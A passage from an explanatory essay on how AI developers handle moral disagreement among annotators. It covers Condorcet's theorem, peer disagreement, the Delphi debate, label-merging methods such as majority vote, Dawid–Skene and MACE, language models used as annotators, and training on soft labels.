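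Suppose annotators share an upbringing that guides them well on five items out of six, where each of them is right with a probability of 0.8, but misleads them on the sixth, where the probability drops to 0.2. On average, each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time. A majority of five is right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if the annotators were independent. Adding annotators cannot raise this above 83 per cent, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the sixth item. A unanimous answer from the five is right with a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.99 if they were independent.

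A defender of the theorem can try to restore independence by considering each kind of item separately. The annotators' remaining errors may well be independent of each other on items where their upbringing misleads them, but they are usually wrong on those items, so the other assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general tension between the two assumptions and concludes that they are almost never justified together. It prefers weaker theorems in which larger groups tend to do better but don't become infallible.

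The second assumption is even harder to defend in ethics, because nobody can measure p. Developers who collect labels for photographs can include some that they can already label correctly and check each annotator's answers. They could do something similar with moral questions that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether it is wrong to torture an animal for fun. But a person's reliability depends on the kind of question, and someone who answers the torture question correctly may be no more accurate than chance on privacy between spouses. Scoring annotators against the majority would assume that the majority is right, which is the point in dispute.

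We also can't tell from the labels whether snooping is acceptable, because we would get the same labels either way. If each of the thousand people is equally reliable on the messages item and judges independently, a 600–400 split suggests that each person's chance of being right, p, is about 0.6 if snooping is acceptable and about 0.4 if it is wrong.

Talat and colleagues describe a contest where people guessed the weight of an ox and their average came very close to the true weight. They think treating morality like this is a category error, because there is no scale to check the result. This is a good objection to relying on the average, but it doesn't refute moral realism, since a question can have an answer that we can't measure. Robinson adds that if ethics resembles physics, a vote may produce a "folk morality" about as accurate as folk physics. Past majorities have accepted slavery,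 so anyone who thinks that slavery was always wrong already believes that crowds can do worse than chance on a moral question.

Moral agreement can still be evidence. If people from very different backgrounds reach the same verdict for different reasons, their agreement is less likely to come from a single shared prejudice. But three votes out of five from one pool of crowdworkers are weak evidence at best.

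### When equally good judges disagree

Condorcet's theorem treats each annotator as an instrument with an error rate. Philosophers who study disagreement usually take the perspective of the person who disagrees. They ask how she should respond when she learns that an *epistemic peer*, someone with the same evidence who is equally good at assessing it, has reached the opposite conclusion.

In a much-discussed example from David Christensen, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally accurate in the past, and neither has any special reason to doubt the other tonight. Most people think each friend should become much less confident in their own answer.

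On the *conciliatory* view, moral disagreement between peers calls for the same response. Suppose one annotator is 90 per cent confident that reading the messages is wrong, and a peer is 90 per cent confident that it is acceptable. If each gives the other's judgement as much weight as their own, both should end up close to 50 per cent. To stay at 90, each would have to assume that the other had made the mistake, and neither has better grounds than the other for assuming so.

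On the *steadfast* view, at least one of them may keep her confidence. Thomas Kelly argued that what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the first annotator has assessed the arguments about privacy correctly, those arguments are still good after she meets someone who has misjudged them. Defenders of this view also worry that a consistent conciliator might have to give up most of her moral convictions, since thoughtful people disagree about most serious moral questions. She might have to give up conciliation too, because philosophers disagree about that.

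Adam Elga, who defends giving peers equal weight, replies that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions as well, so neither has good reason to count the other as a peer on the subject. The friends in the restaurant have a record of past bills that they could check with a calculator, but there is no such record for moral judgement. This makes conciliation less demanding in practice, but it also means the developer can't tell which annotators are peers, for the same reason that the developer can't measure p.

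I find the restaurant case persuasive for arithmetic and much less so for ethics, but a developer doesn't have to settle the debate between the annotators. Robinson observes that an AI system may not be entitled to stand by its moral beliefs, even if people are entitled to stand by theirs. The system might have access to moral truth only through what people tell it. If so, their conflicting testimony gives it a reason for uncertainty that those people may not have.

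### How a system should decide when people disagree

In her paper, Robinson imagines an "AI Decider" that has to make choices affecting people who disagree about what is right. She compares their disagreement with two easier kinds.

When Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, there is a fact about who is right, so the system should treat their opinions as evidence. If it already knows the cinema is closed, it can ignore Alice. When Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, so the system should look for a fair arrangement. Moral disagreement is harder because people can reasonably treat it in either of these ways, or in a third way that doesn't use the opinions of those who disagree at all.

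Suppose a home assistant stores a couple's messages, and one partner, who suspects an affair, asks it to show the other's messages. The assistant has only the five annotators' views to base its decision on.

- A *moral solution* applies a principle to the case. The assistant might refuse because people have a right to private correspondence, and it would refuse even if all five annotators disagreed.
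- A *compromise solution* uses the annotators' views as claims to be treated fairly. The assistant might hold a vote, or look for an option that both sides could live with, such as offering to pass on a question to the other partner.
- An *epistemic solution* uses the same views as evidence of what is right. The assistant might regard the case for showing the messages as slightly stronger, but still refuse because a wrongful disclosure would be much worse than a needless refusal.

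Robinson thinks moral solutions are the weakest. Picking a moral theory doesn't deal with the disagreement, because people also disagree about which theory is true. A designer could instead look for principles that everyone accepts, perhaps human rights, or that people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society, as John Rawls proposed. Such principles may narrow the dispute, but people who agree on a right to privacy can still disagree about whether a suspicious spouse may override it. People can also disagree about whether an imaginary agreement binds anyone.

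It is harder to choose between the other two. Compromise seems more likely to produce decisions that people will accept, but an epistemic method can also give everyone's view equal weight, and no compromise is guaranteed to please everybody. Epistemic methods aim at moral truth, but they may do badly if the system misunderstands what counts as moral evidence. Robinson also considers whether doubts about the existence of moral facts favour compromise, which doesn't presuppose any. She thinks not. If the aim is to act morally, assuming that there are moral facts costs nothing, and those facts might themselves require a compromise. (Robinson assumes throughout that there are moral facts, and grants that compromise may be the only sensible approach if there are none.)

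The two approaches can also be layered. Robinson gives the example of a rule requiring seat belts, which some people support because it saves lives and others reject because it restricts freedom. A system might be unsure whether the rule is right but sure that people should settle such matters by compromise. If people disagree about that too, the system could treat their opinions as evidence of which procedure is best, conclude that it is a vote, and then hold one. The result might be a small fine for not wearing a belt. However many layers the designer adds, the system has to start with some method that isn't open to debate.

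Robinson proposes that designers make every choice, including the starting point, to minimise *moral risk*, which combines the chance of getting things morally wrong with how much would be lost. The best starting point therefore depends on the details. A system that inferred people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases and then struck a compromise between them would probably be riskier than one that drew evidence from the considered views of moral philosophers. With better information about what people think, the compromise might be safer.

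The proposal is useful for comparing actual designs, where one option is often plainly more reckless than another, but I doubt it can settle the deepest disagreements. To compare the risks of showing and withholding the messages, a designer has to decide how bad a breach of privacy is, which is much of what the annotators disagree about. Robinson acknowledges that hedging between theories may not look safer to someone already confident that one of them is true, and she leaves open how to weigh the risks.

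### Delphi's judgements and its score

Researchers trained Delphi on moral labels and called the resulting model descriptive. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million examples from four older datasets. About 1.5 million of them came from Social Chemistry, in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations.

The researchers used templates to generate more examples from many of these judgements. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the opposite claim, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to reject it. They also varied the punctuation and phrasing. The 1.7 million training examples therefore come from a smaller number of separate human judgements. ETHICS, another source, supplied short scenarios that its creators had chosen because they were clear-cut, so some contested items were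 filtered out before training began.

The preprint reports that Delphi made correct predictions on 92.8 per cent of new examples, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then a leading language model. The researchers scored the two models differently. For Delphi, three crowdworkers rated whether each answer was plausible, and the researchers took the majority rating. For GPT-3, which had seen no examples of the task, they compared the answers with the labels automatically. When GPT-3 had 30 examples and human raters judged its answers, it scored 82.8 per cent. Delphi's accuracy falls to 80.4 per cent when its free-form verdicts have to match one of three labels: good, bad or a matter of discretion. The 2025 journal version adds GPT-4, which scored 79.5 per cent without examples. These results are old and show little about how Delphi would compare with current models.

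For contested items, the bigger problem is what counts as correct. Raters shown the messages item might find both "it's okay" and "it's wrong" plausible, so Delphi could score well without having learned that people disagree about it. To describe moral opinion fully, it would have to report that disagreement. Jiang and colleagues list this as an open problem in the preprint and ask whether machines could learn to express uncertainty or to spread their confidence over conflicting judgements.

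Some independent evidence suggests that Delphi reflects its annotators. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi adapted versions of standard questionnaires on moral values. Delphi's answers gave most importance to personal autonomy, care and fairness, a pattern that earlier research associates with younger and more liberal Americans. It also agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally, and with none that permitted harming someone for the greater good. This evidence is indirect, because nobody gave the same questionnaires to the crowdworkers who supplied the labels. It still suggests that a label predicted by Delphi is mainly evidence about the sort of people who labelled its training data.

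### The case against Delphi and the replies

Talat and colleagues describe systems like Delphi as "unsafe at any accuracy", and their main objection is not to Delphi's mistakes. A later version of the Delphi preprint responds to them by name, and the 2025 paper includes further changes relevant to their objections.

Their central claim is that a model that generates moral judgements can't be merely descriptive, because calling an act wrong means saying that people shouldn't do it. In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison shows that a project can collect and predict moral judgements without prescribing anything. But the survey's results are attributed to the people surveyed, while Delphi just prints "it's wrong". The preprint itself contrasts the descriptive statement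 "people think abandoning babies is bad" with the prescriptive "abandoning babies is bad", and Delphi's outputs take the prescriptive form.

The 2025 paper is more careful. It says that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants and is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. This answers the objection as it applies to the researchers' own claims. An output such as "most of our annotators would call this wrong" would answer it for users too.

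Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for machine-written stories, and other researchers have used it to steer agents in a text-based game away from harmful actions. In both cases, a prediction of what crowdworkers would say becomes the standard for what a system does. Such uses may be beneficial, but they need a moral justification, and accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' answers can't provide one.

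A second objection concerns conflict among the labels. Talat and colleagues accept diverse judgements as a description, but argue that a normative system built from them would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely begin with inconsistent intuitions and work towards consistent principles. In *reflective equilibrium*, the method Rawls made famous, a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases in light of each other until they agree. This reply succeeds because conflicting inputs don't have to produce a conflicting result. It doesn't show that Delphi has carried out the process, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it has. Delphi's outputs still seem inconsistent, since they rate practising the drums as acceptable at 12.15 pm and rude at 12.30.

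The 2025 paper describes a hybrid version intended to do better. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts derived from ten moral rules such as "do not kill". It then searches for the overall judgement that violates the fewest logical constraints. The hybrid judges "mass genocide for greater good" to be wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank. The fall is a loss if the aim is to predict the crowd's judgements, but someone whose aim is to judge what is right would want to know which of those judgements the rules had overturned.

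The third objection is that average opinion can be prejudiced, which the replies largely concede. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3 per cent of cases, most often for poor and homeless people and for people from regions in conflict. After further training on 200,000 answers to questions from Delphi's users, many of them about race and gender, this fell to 0.7 per cent. Changing "have" to "should have" made a bigger difference, reducing the original model's failures to 0.2 per cent, so some of those failures may have been accurate descriptions of an unfair world. The researchers were judging Delphi by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they call a prescriptive standard in the preprint, and not by their annotators' opinions.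 That standard is sensible, but by choosing it they went beyond describing what people think.

Talat and colleagues also complain that many of the labels aren't moral. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, but that is a matter of health. The 2025 paper defends a broad collection by citing psychologists who see no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions. That defense covers mowing the lawn late at night, which is inconsiderate, but not drinking the soy milk, because a person who risks her own allergic reaction needn't be breaking any social convention.

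The last objection, from Talat and colleagues, is that nobody is answerable for Delphi's verdicts. A crowdworker can explain her judgement and change her mind when challenged, but Delphi combines the judgements of many crowdworkers into new verdicts that none of them has made. Talat and colleagues think societies improve their moral views through argument, so a system that issues verdicts without taking part in that argument does damage even when most people agree with it. They would rather engineers built specific safeguards modelled on the seat belt, which protects passengers without making moral judgements.

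Jiang and colleagues answer that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, too quickly and in too many places for people to supervise them all. They also say that humans should decide whether and how to apply a system like Delphi, and support regulation to prevent its misuse. The hybrid version helps a little, because a user can trace which rule or prediction led to a verdict. These are reasons to want better safeguards, and perhaps to use predicted judgements in some of them. These reasons don't establish who should answer to a person harmed by one of Delphi's verdicts, or how that person could contest it.

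## Merging several judgements into one label

An ordinary classifier is trained on one label per item, so a developer with five conflicting judgements about an item has to reduce them to one or leave the item out. Most developers take a majority vote, drop the items that divided people, ask an expert to decide, or give more weight to the annotators who seem most reliable. All of these procedures work well when people disagree because somebody made a mistake, but each fails in a different way when they disagree about ethics.

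### Majority vote

In a majority vote, the developer counts the answers on each item and keeps the most common one. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, describe it as the fastest, cheapest and most frequently used method. The label doesn't record the size of the majority, so a vote of three to two produces the same label as a vote of five to zero.

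The label on a divided item also depends heavily on who happened to be asked, as when a developer draws five people at random from a large population in which most people find the action acceptable.

| Share of the population answering "acceptable" | Chance that a majority of five answers "wrong" | Chance that two separate panels of five give different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 43% |
| 70% | 16% | 27% |
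| 80% | 6% | 11% |
| 90% | 1% | 2% |

If opinion on the messages item divides 60–40, two developers who follow the same procedure with different annotators will get opposite labels more than two times in five. Larger panels make this less likely. The majority in a panel of 25 would answer "wrong" about 15 per cent of the time, and in a panel of 101 about 2 per cent. But the developer would be paying a hundred people to find out which answer most of the population favours, and would then discard the rest of the information in their answers.

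When there are more than two possible answers, the most common one may have few supporters. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study of emotion recognition in which raters agreed with the majority judgement less than half the time on average. They also cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 medical images. Agreement was higher, but no radiologist matched the majority on more than 89 per cent of the images, so none of them had given the full set of diagnoses that made up the "expert consensus".

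### Dropping the items that divide people

A cautious developer may decide that a three-to-two vote is too close to use, so she discards every item below a set level of agreement and trains on the rest. The best-known moral dataset built this way is ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues created it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) to test whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgements.

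Hendrycks and colleagues said they wanted clear-cut cases. They told crowdworkers to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't, and they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They kept an example about justice, duties or everyday morality only if at least four of the five other workers who relabelled it agreed. For virtues, all three relabellers had to agree. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster behaved badly, and kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95 per cent of them were for the same verdict.

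The messages item, which split three to two, would have been dropped. But a panel of five still lets many disputed items through. If 60 per cent of a population finds an action acceptable, at least four out of five randomly chosen people will agree about 42 per cent of the time, and in a fifth of those cases they will agree that it is wrong. The item then enters the dataset as if it were uncontroversial. The same filter also removes about a quarter of the items on which the population divides 80–20. A threshold of 95 per cent on 100 votes would almost never let a 60–40 item through if people voted independently, but forum users can read each other's verdicts before they vote.

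To test how much the labels depended on culture, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking annotators in India relabel each short everyday example in the test set. The majority label, with ties broken at random, matched the original 93.9 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. The result is good evidence that the short examples are uncontroversial in more than one country, but weaker evidence that Indian and American annotators agree about morality, because the first group of workers had already removed the items they disagreed on. Taking the majority of ten labels also hides a good deal of dissent. If each Indian annotator had independently agreed with the original label only 75 per cent of the time, the majority would still have matched it on about 95 per cent of items.

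Filtering changes what a model can learn about the difficulty of moral questions. The ETHICS training data labels breaking into a building as wrong and holding a lift for a stranger as fine, but no label records that people were split. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit stories on which the vote was close to even and tested whether models were less confident about these than about the clear-cut ones. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested story gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The three models scored 56, 58 and 69 per cent. The models are long out of date, and nobody trained the same models on unfiltered stories for comparison, so the filter may not be the cause of these scores. Still, users are more likely to ask a system about the kind of contested case that the filter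 removed than about a clear one such as burglary.

Other researchers filter an existing dataset to improve its labels. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) did this with three collections of texts labelled for moral foundations: the Twitter corpus described earlier, a similar one from Reddit, and one of news articles. They measured disagreement on each text by entropy, which is zero when every annotator gives the same label and rises as the labels spread out. (With two possible answers, a three-to-two vote has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69.) Then they removed the texts with the highest entropy, trained a model on part of the remainder and tested it on the rest. As a control, they removed the same number of texts at random.

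Removing high-entropy texts improved the model's scores on the Twitter corpus, made a small difference on Reddit and didn't help on the news articles. It didn't help on the news articles because each annotator had looked for only one foundation and many passages had a single label, so their entropy was zero whether or not the label was right. The Twitter result is harder to interpret because Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before setting aside the test portion. The filtered model was therefore tested on easier texts than the control, and some of the improvement may come from that.

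Their other method removes individual judgements and can leave the text in place. It flags a label when the text is unlike other texts with that label and resembles texts with a different one. This improved scores on all three datasets, and it could catch a misclick that voting would miss. It might do harm on judgements about actions, because it could flag correct labels when similar sentences describe morally different acts. "Killing a bear to save a child" and "killing a bear to please a child" differ by one word, but an annotator who understands them would label them differently.

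### Asking an expert to decide

Adjudication avoids losing the items on which annotators disagree. The developer sends each of these items to a senior annotator or a specialist, along with the original labels and ideally the reasons for them, and uses that person's answer as the label. Some teams instead have the annotators discuss the item and vote again, as the students who labelled the Weibo posts did.

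Adjudication is a sensible way to deal with misreadings, which an adjudicator can often spot in seconds from an annotator's reasons. An adjudicator can also apply a definition more consistently than a rotating crowd of annotators, which is useful when labelling whether a text moralises or which moral foundation it expresses.

But when all five annotators have understood the messages item, an adjudicator can only add a sixth opinion, which then decides the label. A philosopher or marriage counsellor may have thought harder about privacy than a crowdworker, which is a reason to listen to her, but she isn't neutral. A second expert might well overrule her, just as the mental health experts mentioned earlier disagreed about which AI responses were safe. If one person adjudicates the whole dataset, the model will learn that person's morality on the items that split the annotators and the crowd's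 on the rest. The adjudicator also sees only those disputed items, so a mistake or prejudice that all five annotators share goes into the training data uncorrected.

### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

A more ambitious statistical method lets a developer work out from the labels alone which annotators to trust. It comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each contributor to a patient's record gets a detail wrong, without having the patient's "true" answer to check against.

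The problem seems circular, because scoring the annotators requires the right answers, and finding those answers requires knowing which annotators are good. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two estimates until the results stop changing.

1. *Guess the labels.* The usual first guess is the majority answer on each item.
2. *Estimate each annotator's error rates.* Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator answered "wrong" on the "acceptable" items, and how often they answered "acceptable" on the "wrong" ones. Keeping the two rates separate allows for people who are strict or lenient.
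3. *Re-estimate the labels.* For each possible answer k, start with the share of all items that have that answer, π_k. Then multiply by the probability that each annotator j would give the label y_j that they actually gave if k were correct, θ_j(y_j | k):

   P(k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(y_1 | k) × θ_2(y_2 | k) × … × θ_5(y_5 | k)

Dividing each result by the sum of all the results turns them into probabilities.
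4. The procedure repeats from the second step, with the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the probabilities settle.

The method takes the labels that annotators gave to many items, along with who gave each label. It estimates the probability of each answer for each item, and the most probable answer usually becomes the item's single label. It also produces a table of error rates for each annotator.

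Suppose the five annotators have labelled eight items. Dora and Emil believe that private correspondence is inviolable and that a partner's movements are private too. Chloe holds the majority view but misclicked once.

| Items | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Dora | Emil | First guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four items about snooping on a partner because of a suspicion, including the messages item | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
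| Reading a postcard left on the table | acceptable | acceptable | wrong | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Reading a partner's messages aloud at their request | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Two items about snooping to find material for blackmail | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

In the first guess, six items are "acceptable" and the two blackmail items are "wrong". Anna and Ben never answered "wrong" on the six acceptable items, Chloe did once, and Dora and Emil each did four times. With so few items, it is wise to add one imaginary answer of each kind to each person's answers on each group, so that no rate is exactly zero. The estimated rate of calling an acceptable action "wrong" is then 1/8 for Anna and Ben, 2/8 for Chloe, and 5/8 for Dora and Emil. Everyone answered "wrong" on both blackmail items, so everyone's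 estimated rate of calling a wrong action "acceptable" is 1/4.

The next step is to re-estimate the messages item. For "acceptable", the product is 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.75 × 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.168. For "wrong", it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.002. The probability of "acceptable" is therefore 0.99, and it settles at about 0.98 after further rounds, even though the vote was only three to two.

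Dora and Emil answered every item carefully and according to one principle, yet they receive much lower reliability scores than Chloe, who made the only actual mistake. A developer who used these scores to decide whom to rehire would lose the two people who care most about privacy. In a larger dataset with few items about snooping, their error rates would seem acceptable, but the majority would still outvote them on each of those items.

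The algorithm favours Anna's side because there are more people on it. If the developer starts from the opposite guess, that all four suspicion items are "wrong", the same calculation settles on "wrong" with a probability of about 0.95. Dora and Emil now appear reliable, and Anna and Ben appear to often excuse bad behaviour. The first solution fits the labels slightly better because it requires two people to be error-prone instead of three, but nothing else in the data distinguishes the two solutions.

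*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a simpler related model, MACE, which was designed to catch spammers and gives each annotator a single trustworthiness score. In this model, an annotator either copies the true label or ignores the item and answers by habit, such as always clicking the first button. The model estimates the true labels, the scores and the habits together. Hovy and colleagues assume that an annotator "always produces the correct label when he tries to", which they admit is unrealistic. This assumption rules out sincere disagreement with the true label. If the first guesses in the table are correct, the model fits Dora best as someone who tries on a third of the items and clicks "wrong" on the rest without reading them.

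Both kinds of model are useful when the questions have correct answers. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks that experts had also labelled. On one, in which annotators judged whether a sentence followed from another, MACE recovered 93 per cent of the expert labels, compared with 90 per cent for majority vote. It was one percentage point better at putting events in order and no better at identifying word senses, where almost everyone was right. They also make a good argument for giving annotators different weights rather than removing some of them. Removing the annotator who agrees least with the others always raises agreement, however good that person's work is, so a developer who kept doing this would end up with only one annotator.

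### What happens to minorities and spammers

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested these methods on 150 simulated annotators, with about 80 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in another. Each item received five labels, and on some items the two groups had different true opinions. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two similar models recovered the majority's opinions accurately throughout. As the share of divisive items rose, they got more of the minority's opinions wrong, which is unavoidable because a single label can't match both groups when they disagree.

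Their own model, NUTMEG, changes MACE so that each group has its own true label on each item. In the simulation, it recovered most of the minority's opinions, and its estimates of each annotator's carefulness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulation suits NUTMEG unusually well, because every member of a group shares the same opinion, as the model assumes. A developer must also know the groups in advance, but Dora and Emil may have nothing in common except their view of privacy.

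Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked at 22 datasets and found only two with usable records of which annotators had been caught spamming. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and quality checks had identified 19 of them as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their opinions of crowdwork, and 40 were spammers. The researchers ranked the annotators by MACE score, by average kappa with the other annotators, and by CrowdTruth, a measure that penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. They then removed annotators one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked.

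On the crowdwork survey, removing nobody classified about 81 per cent of workers correctly as spammers or honest workers, and no method did better. On the harmful language data, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody only while they removed fewer than a tenth of the annotators. Most methods also reduced the variety of opinion in the remaining labels, CrowdTruth most of all, and the average label eventually moved away from the honest annotators' average.

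Spammers don't behave as the methods assume. Most were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. On a moral dataset where most actions are acceptable, an annotator who always clicks "acceptable" will agree with the others far more often than a conscientious dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 per cent of annotators on the basis of their labels. Spammers made up 15 and 19 per cent, so a developer has to find most of them by other means, such as attention checks or the time they spent on each item.

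### Is one label enough?

There is still a respectable case for merging. One reason is money. Five judgements per item are enough to identify the majority on most lopsided questions, but it takes about 92 to estimate a 60–40 division to within ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. With a budget of 5,000 judgements, a developer could label 1,000 items by majority vote or measure opinion that precisely on 54. (A model can pool evidence from similar items, so the real trade-off is less severe.)

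Majority voting also removes most accidental errors. If each annotator independently misclicks 5 per cent of the time on items with an obvious answer, a single annotator's label will be wrong about once in 20 items, and the majority label of five annotators about once in 860. A soft label would preserve those misclicks as though they were opinions.

Some actions are clearly wrong. If one annotator in twenty thinks it is fine to read someone's messages in order to blackmail them, few developers will want a system to give that view 5 per cent of the weight. Prejudice is a stronger example, because a dataset that preserves every perspective also preserves bigoted ones.

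Cabitza and colleagues argue against making agreement the goal, a position they call *perspectivism*. They reject the assumptions, identified earlier by Aroyo and Welty, that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is always bad. When people can legitimately classify an item in several ways, the minority's labels contain information that the merged label lacks. Cabitza and colleagues find such disagreement even in medicine, where people usually expect a single right answer.

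Weak perspectivists collect many judgements from varied people but may still combine them into one label, ideally requiring a large majority. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgements through training and testing, for instance by including the messages item five times in the training data, three times with one label and twice with the other. Cabitza and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on unmerged labels predicted better, and argue that such models can represent more than the majority's view.

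The perspectivists are right about contested items when the target is descriptive, because the model then has to predict the split. Their argument is weaker when the target is normative. A minority view isn't correct merely because people sincerely hold it, so the developer can't learn how much weight it deserves by keeping it in the data. She can't learn that from a majority vote either, for the reasons that make Condorcet's theorem hard to apply to ethics. The blackmail example feels decisive because we already know the answer from something other than counting labels.

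Merging is easiest to defend when a second look or the annotators' own reasons suggest that the disagreement came from careless mistakes. Whichever labels developers train on, they should keep the individual ones and publish them if they can do so without identifying anyone. Mokhberian and colleagues, who remove disagreement to improve their models, also ask for this, because nobody can audit a dataset that contains only merged labels.

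### Language models as annotators

Developers can now use a language model to produce the labels. Models are cheap to run and don't get tired, and if their judgements are as good as people's, they could remove much of the error that voting is meant to correct.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared how well three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) and nearly 700 human annotators identified the moral foundations expressed in more than 100,000 texts. They estimated the correct labels with a version of Dawid–Skene, treating each model as another annotator. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4 per cent of the foundations that were present, compared with 52.7 per cent for the humans, but wrongly reported 16.1 per cent of those that were absent, compared with 10.1 per cent for the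 humans.

These figures suggest that models detect moral language that people overlook. Skorski and Landowska checked some posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and an independent expert agreed with the models' labels in most cases. But that is one person's judgement, and the task allows for very different standards. For example, the guidelines for the Twitter corpus included a warning against unfounded speculation about what an author meant. An annotator who took the warning seriously would report fewer foundations than a model that had not been given it.

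The merging rule also affects how models score, so whether a model appears to beat human annotators depends partly on how the human labels were merged. In earlier work, Skorski and Landowska counted a moral foundation as present if any annotator had reported it, and by that standard the models missed more than expected. They criticise another comparison for using strict majority votes, which left out the more nuanced texts.

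Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, use no human labels during training. They apply an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization to four open models. It starts with a few randomly labelled items and repeatedly proposes labels for others. It tends to keep a proposed label if this makes it easier for the model to predict each label from the rest, and it penalises contradictions. On about 2,000 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, its labels matched the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time. Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on human labels. On the human rights statements that Jiang and colleagues had used to test Delphi, the method's failure rate was 4.1 per cent, compared with 9.85 per cent for the ordinary chat versions of the same models.

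This reduces error if the reference labels are right, and the human rights result suggests that it can also correct some prejudices. But the algorithm searches for a single coherent set of answers, and Alizadeh and colleagues score it against single labels. Their other main benchmark, ETHICS, excludes contested items, so high accuracy there shows that the models' answers match human judgements on questions where people agree.

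A developer can't restore the missing disagreement by asking the same model five times, because the answers all come from the same training and will tend to share the same mistakes. Several different models give more varied answers, but there is no reason to expect them to disagree on the same cases as people, or in the same proportions.

Language models are probably most useful for now as a second reader that flags labels for a person to check. If a model replaces all five annotators, it might label the messages item "acceptable" because that is consistent with its answers about diaries and location history. The developer would then have no record of Dora and Emil's objections, because nobody would have asked them. With a majority vote, the developer can still find those objections if the original labels were kept.

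## Training on the spread of judgements

A developer who has kept Dora and Emil's objections can use them in training by replacing the label "acceptable" on the messages item with a soft label of 0.6 for "acceptable" and 0.4 for "wrong". She then trains the model to predict that split, as a descriptive target requires.

### Cross-entropy with a soft label

The cross-entropy formula stays the same, but with a soft label both of its terms count. If the model's estimate for "acceptable" is q, its loss on the messages item is

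L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

| Estimate for "acceptable" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 0.856 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.229 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest at q = 0.6, so training no longer pushes the model towards near-certainty. (Setting the slope of L(q) to zero gives 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so q = 0.6.) The strong perspectivists enter the item once per annotator, which gives the same average loss.

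Even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.673 nats on this item (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). This minimum loss is the entropy of the split. Many researchers subtract it and report the difference, the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the estimate matches the split exactly. An estimate of 0.85 has a KL divergence of 0.183 nats.

Accuracy has a ceiling too on items where people disagree. If a model correctly predicts that 60 per cent of people would accept the snooping, its best guess about a randomly chosen person is "acceptable", which is right only 60 per cent of the time. A developer who saw 60 per cent accuracy on such items might think the model needed more training, although more training could not raise the score.

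### Two meanings of an output of 0.6

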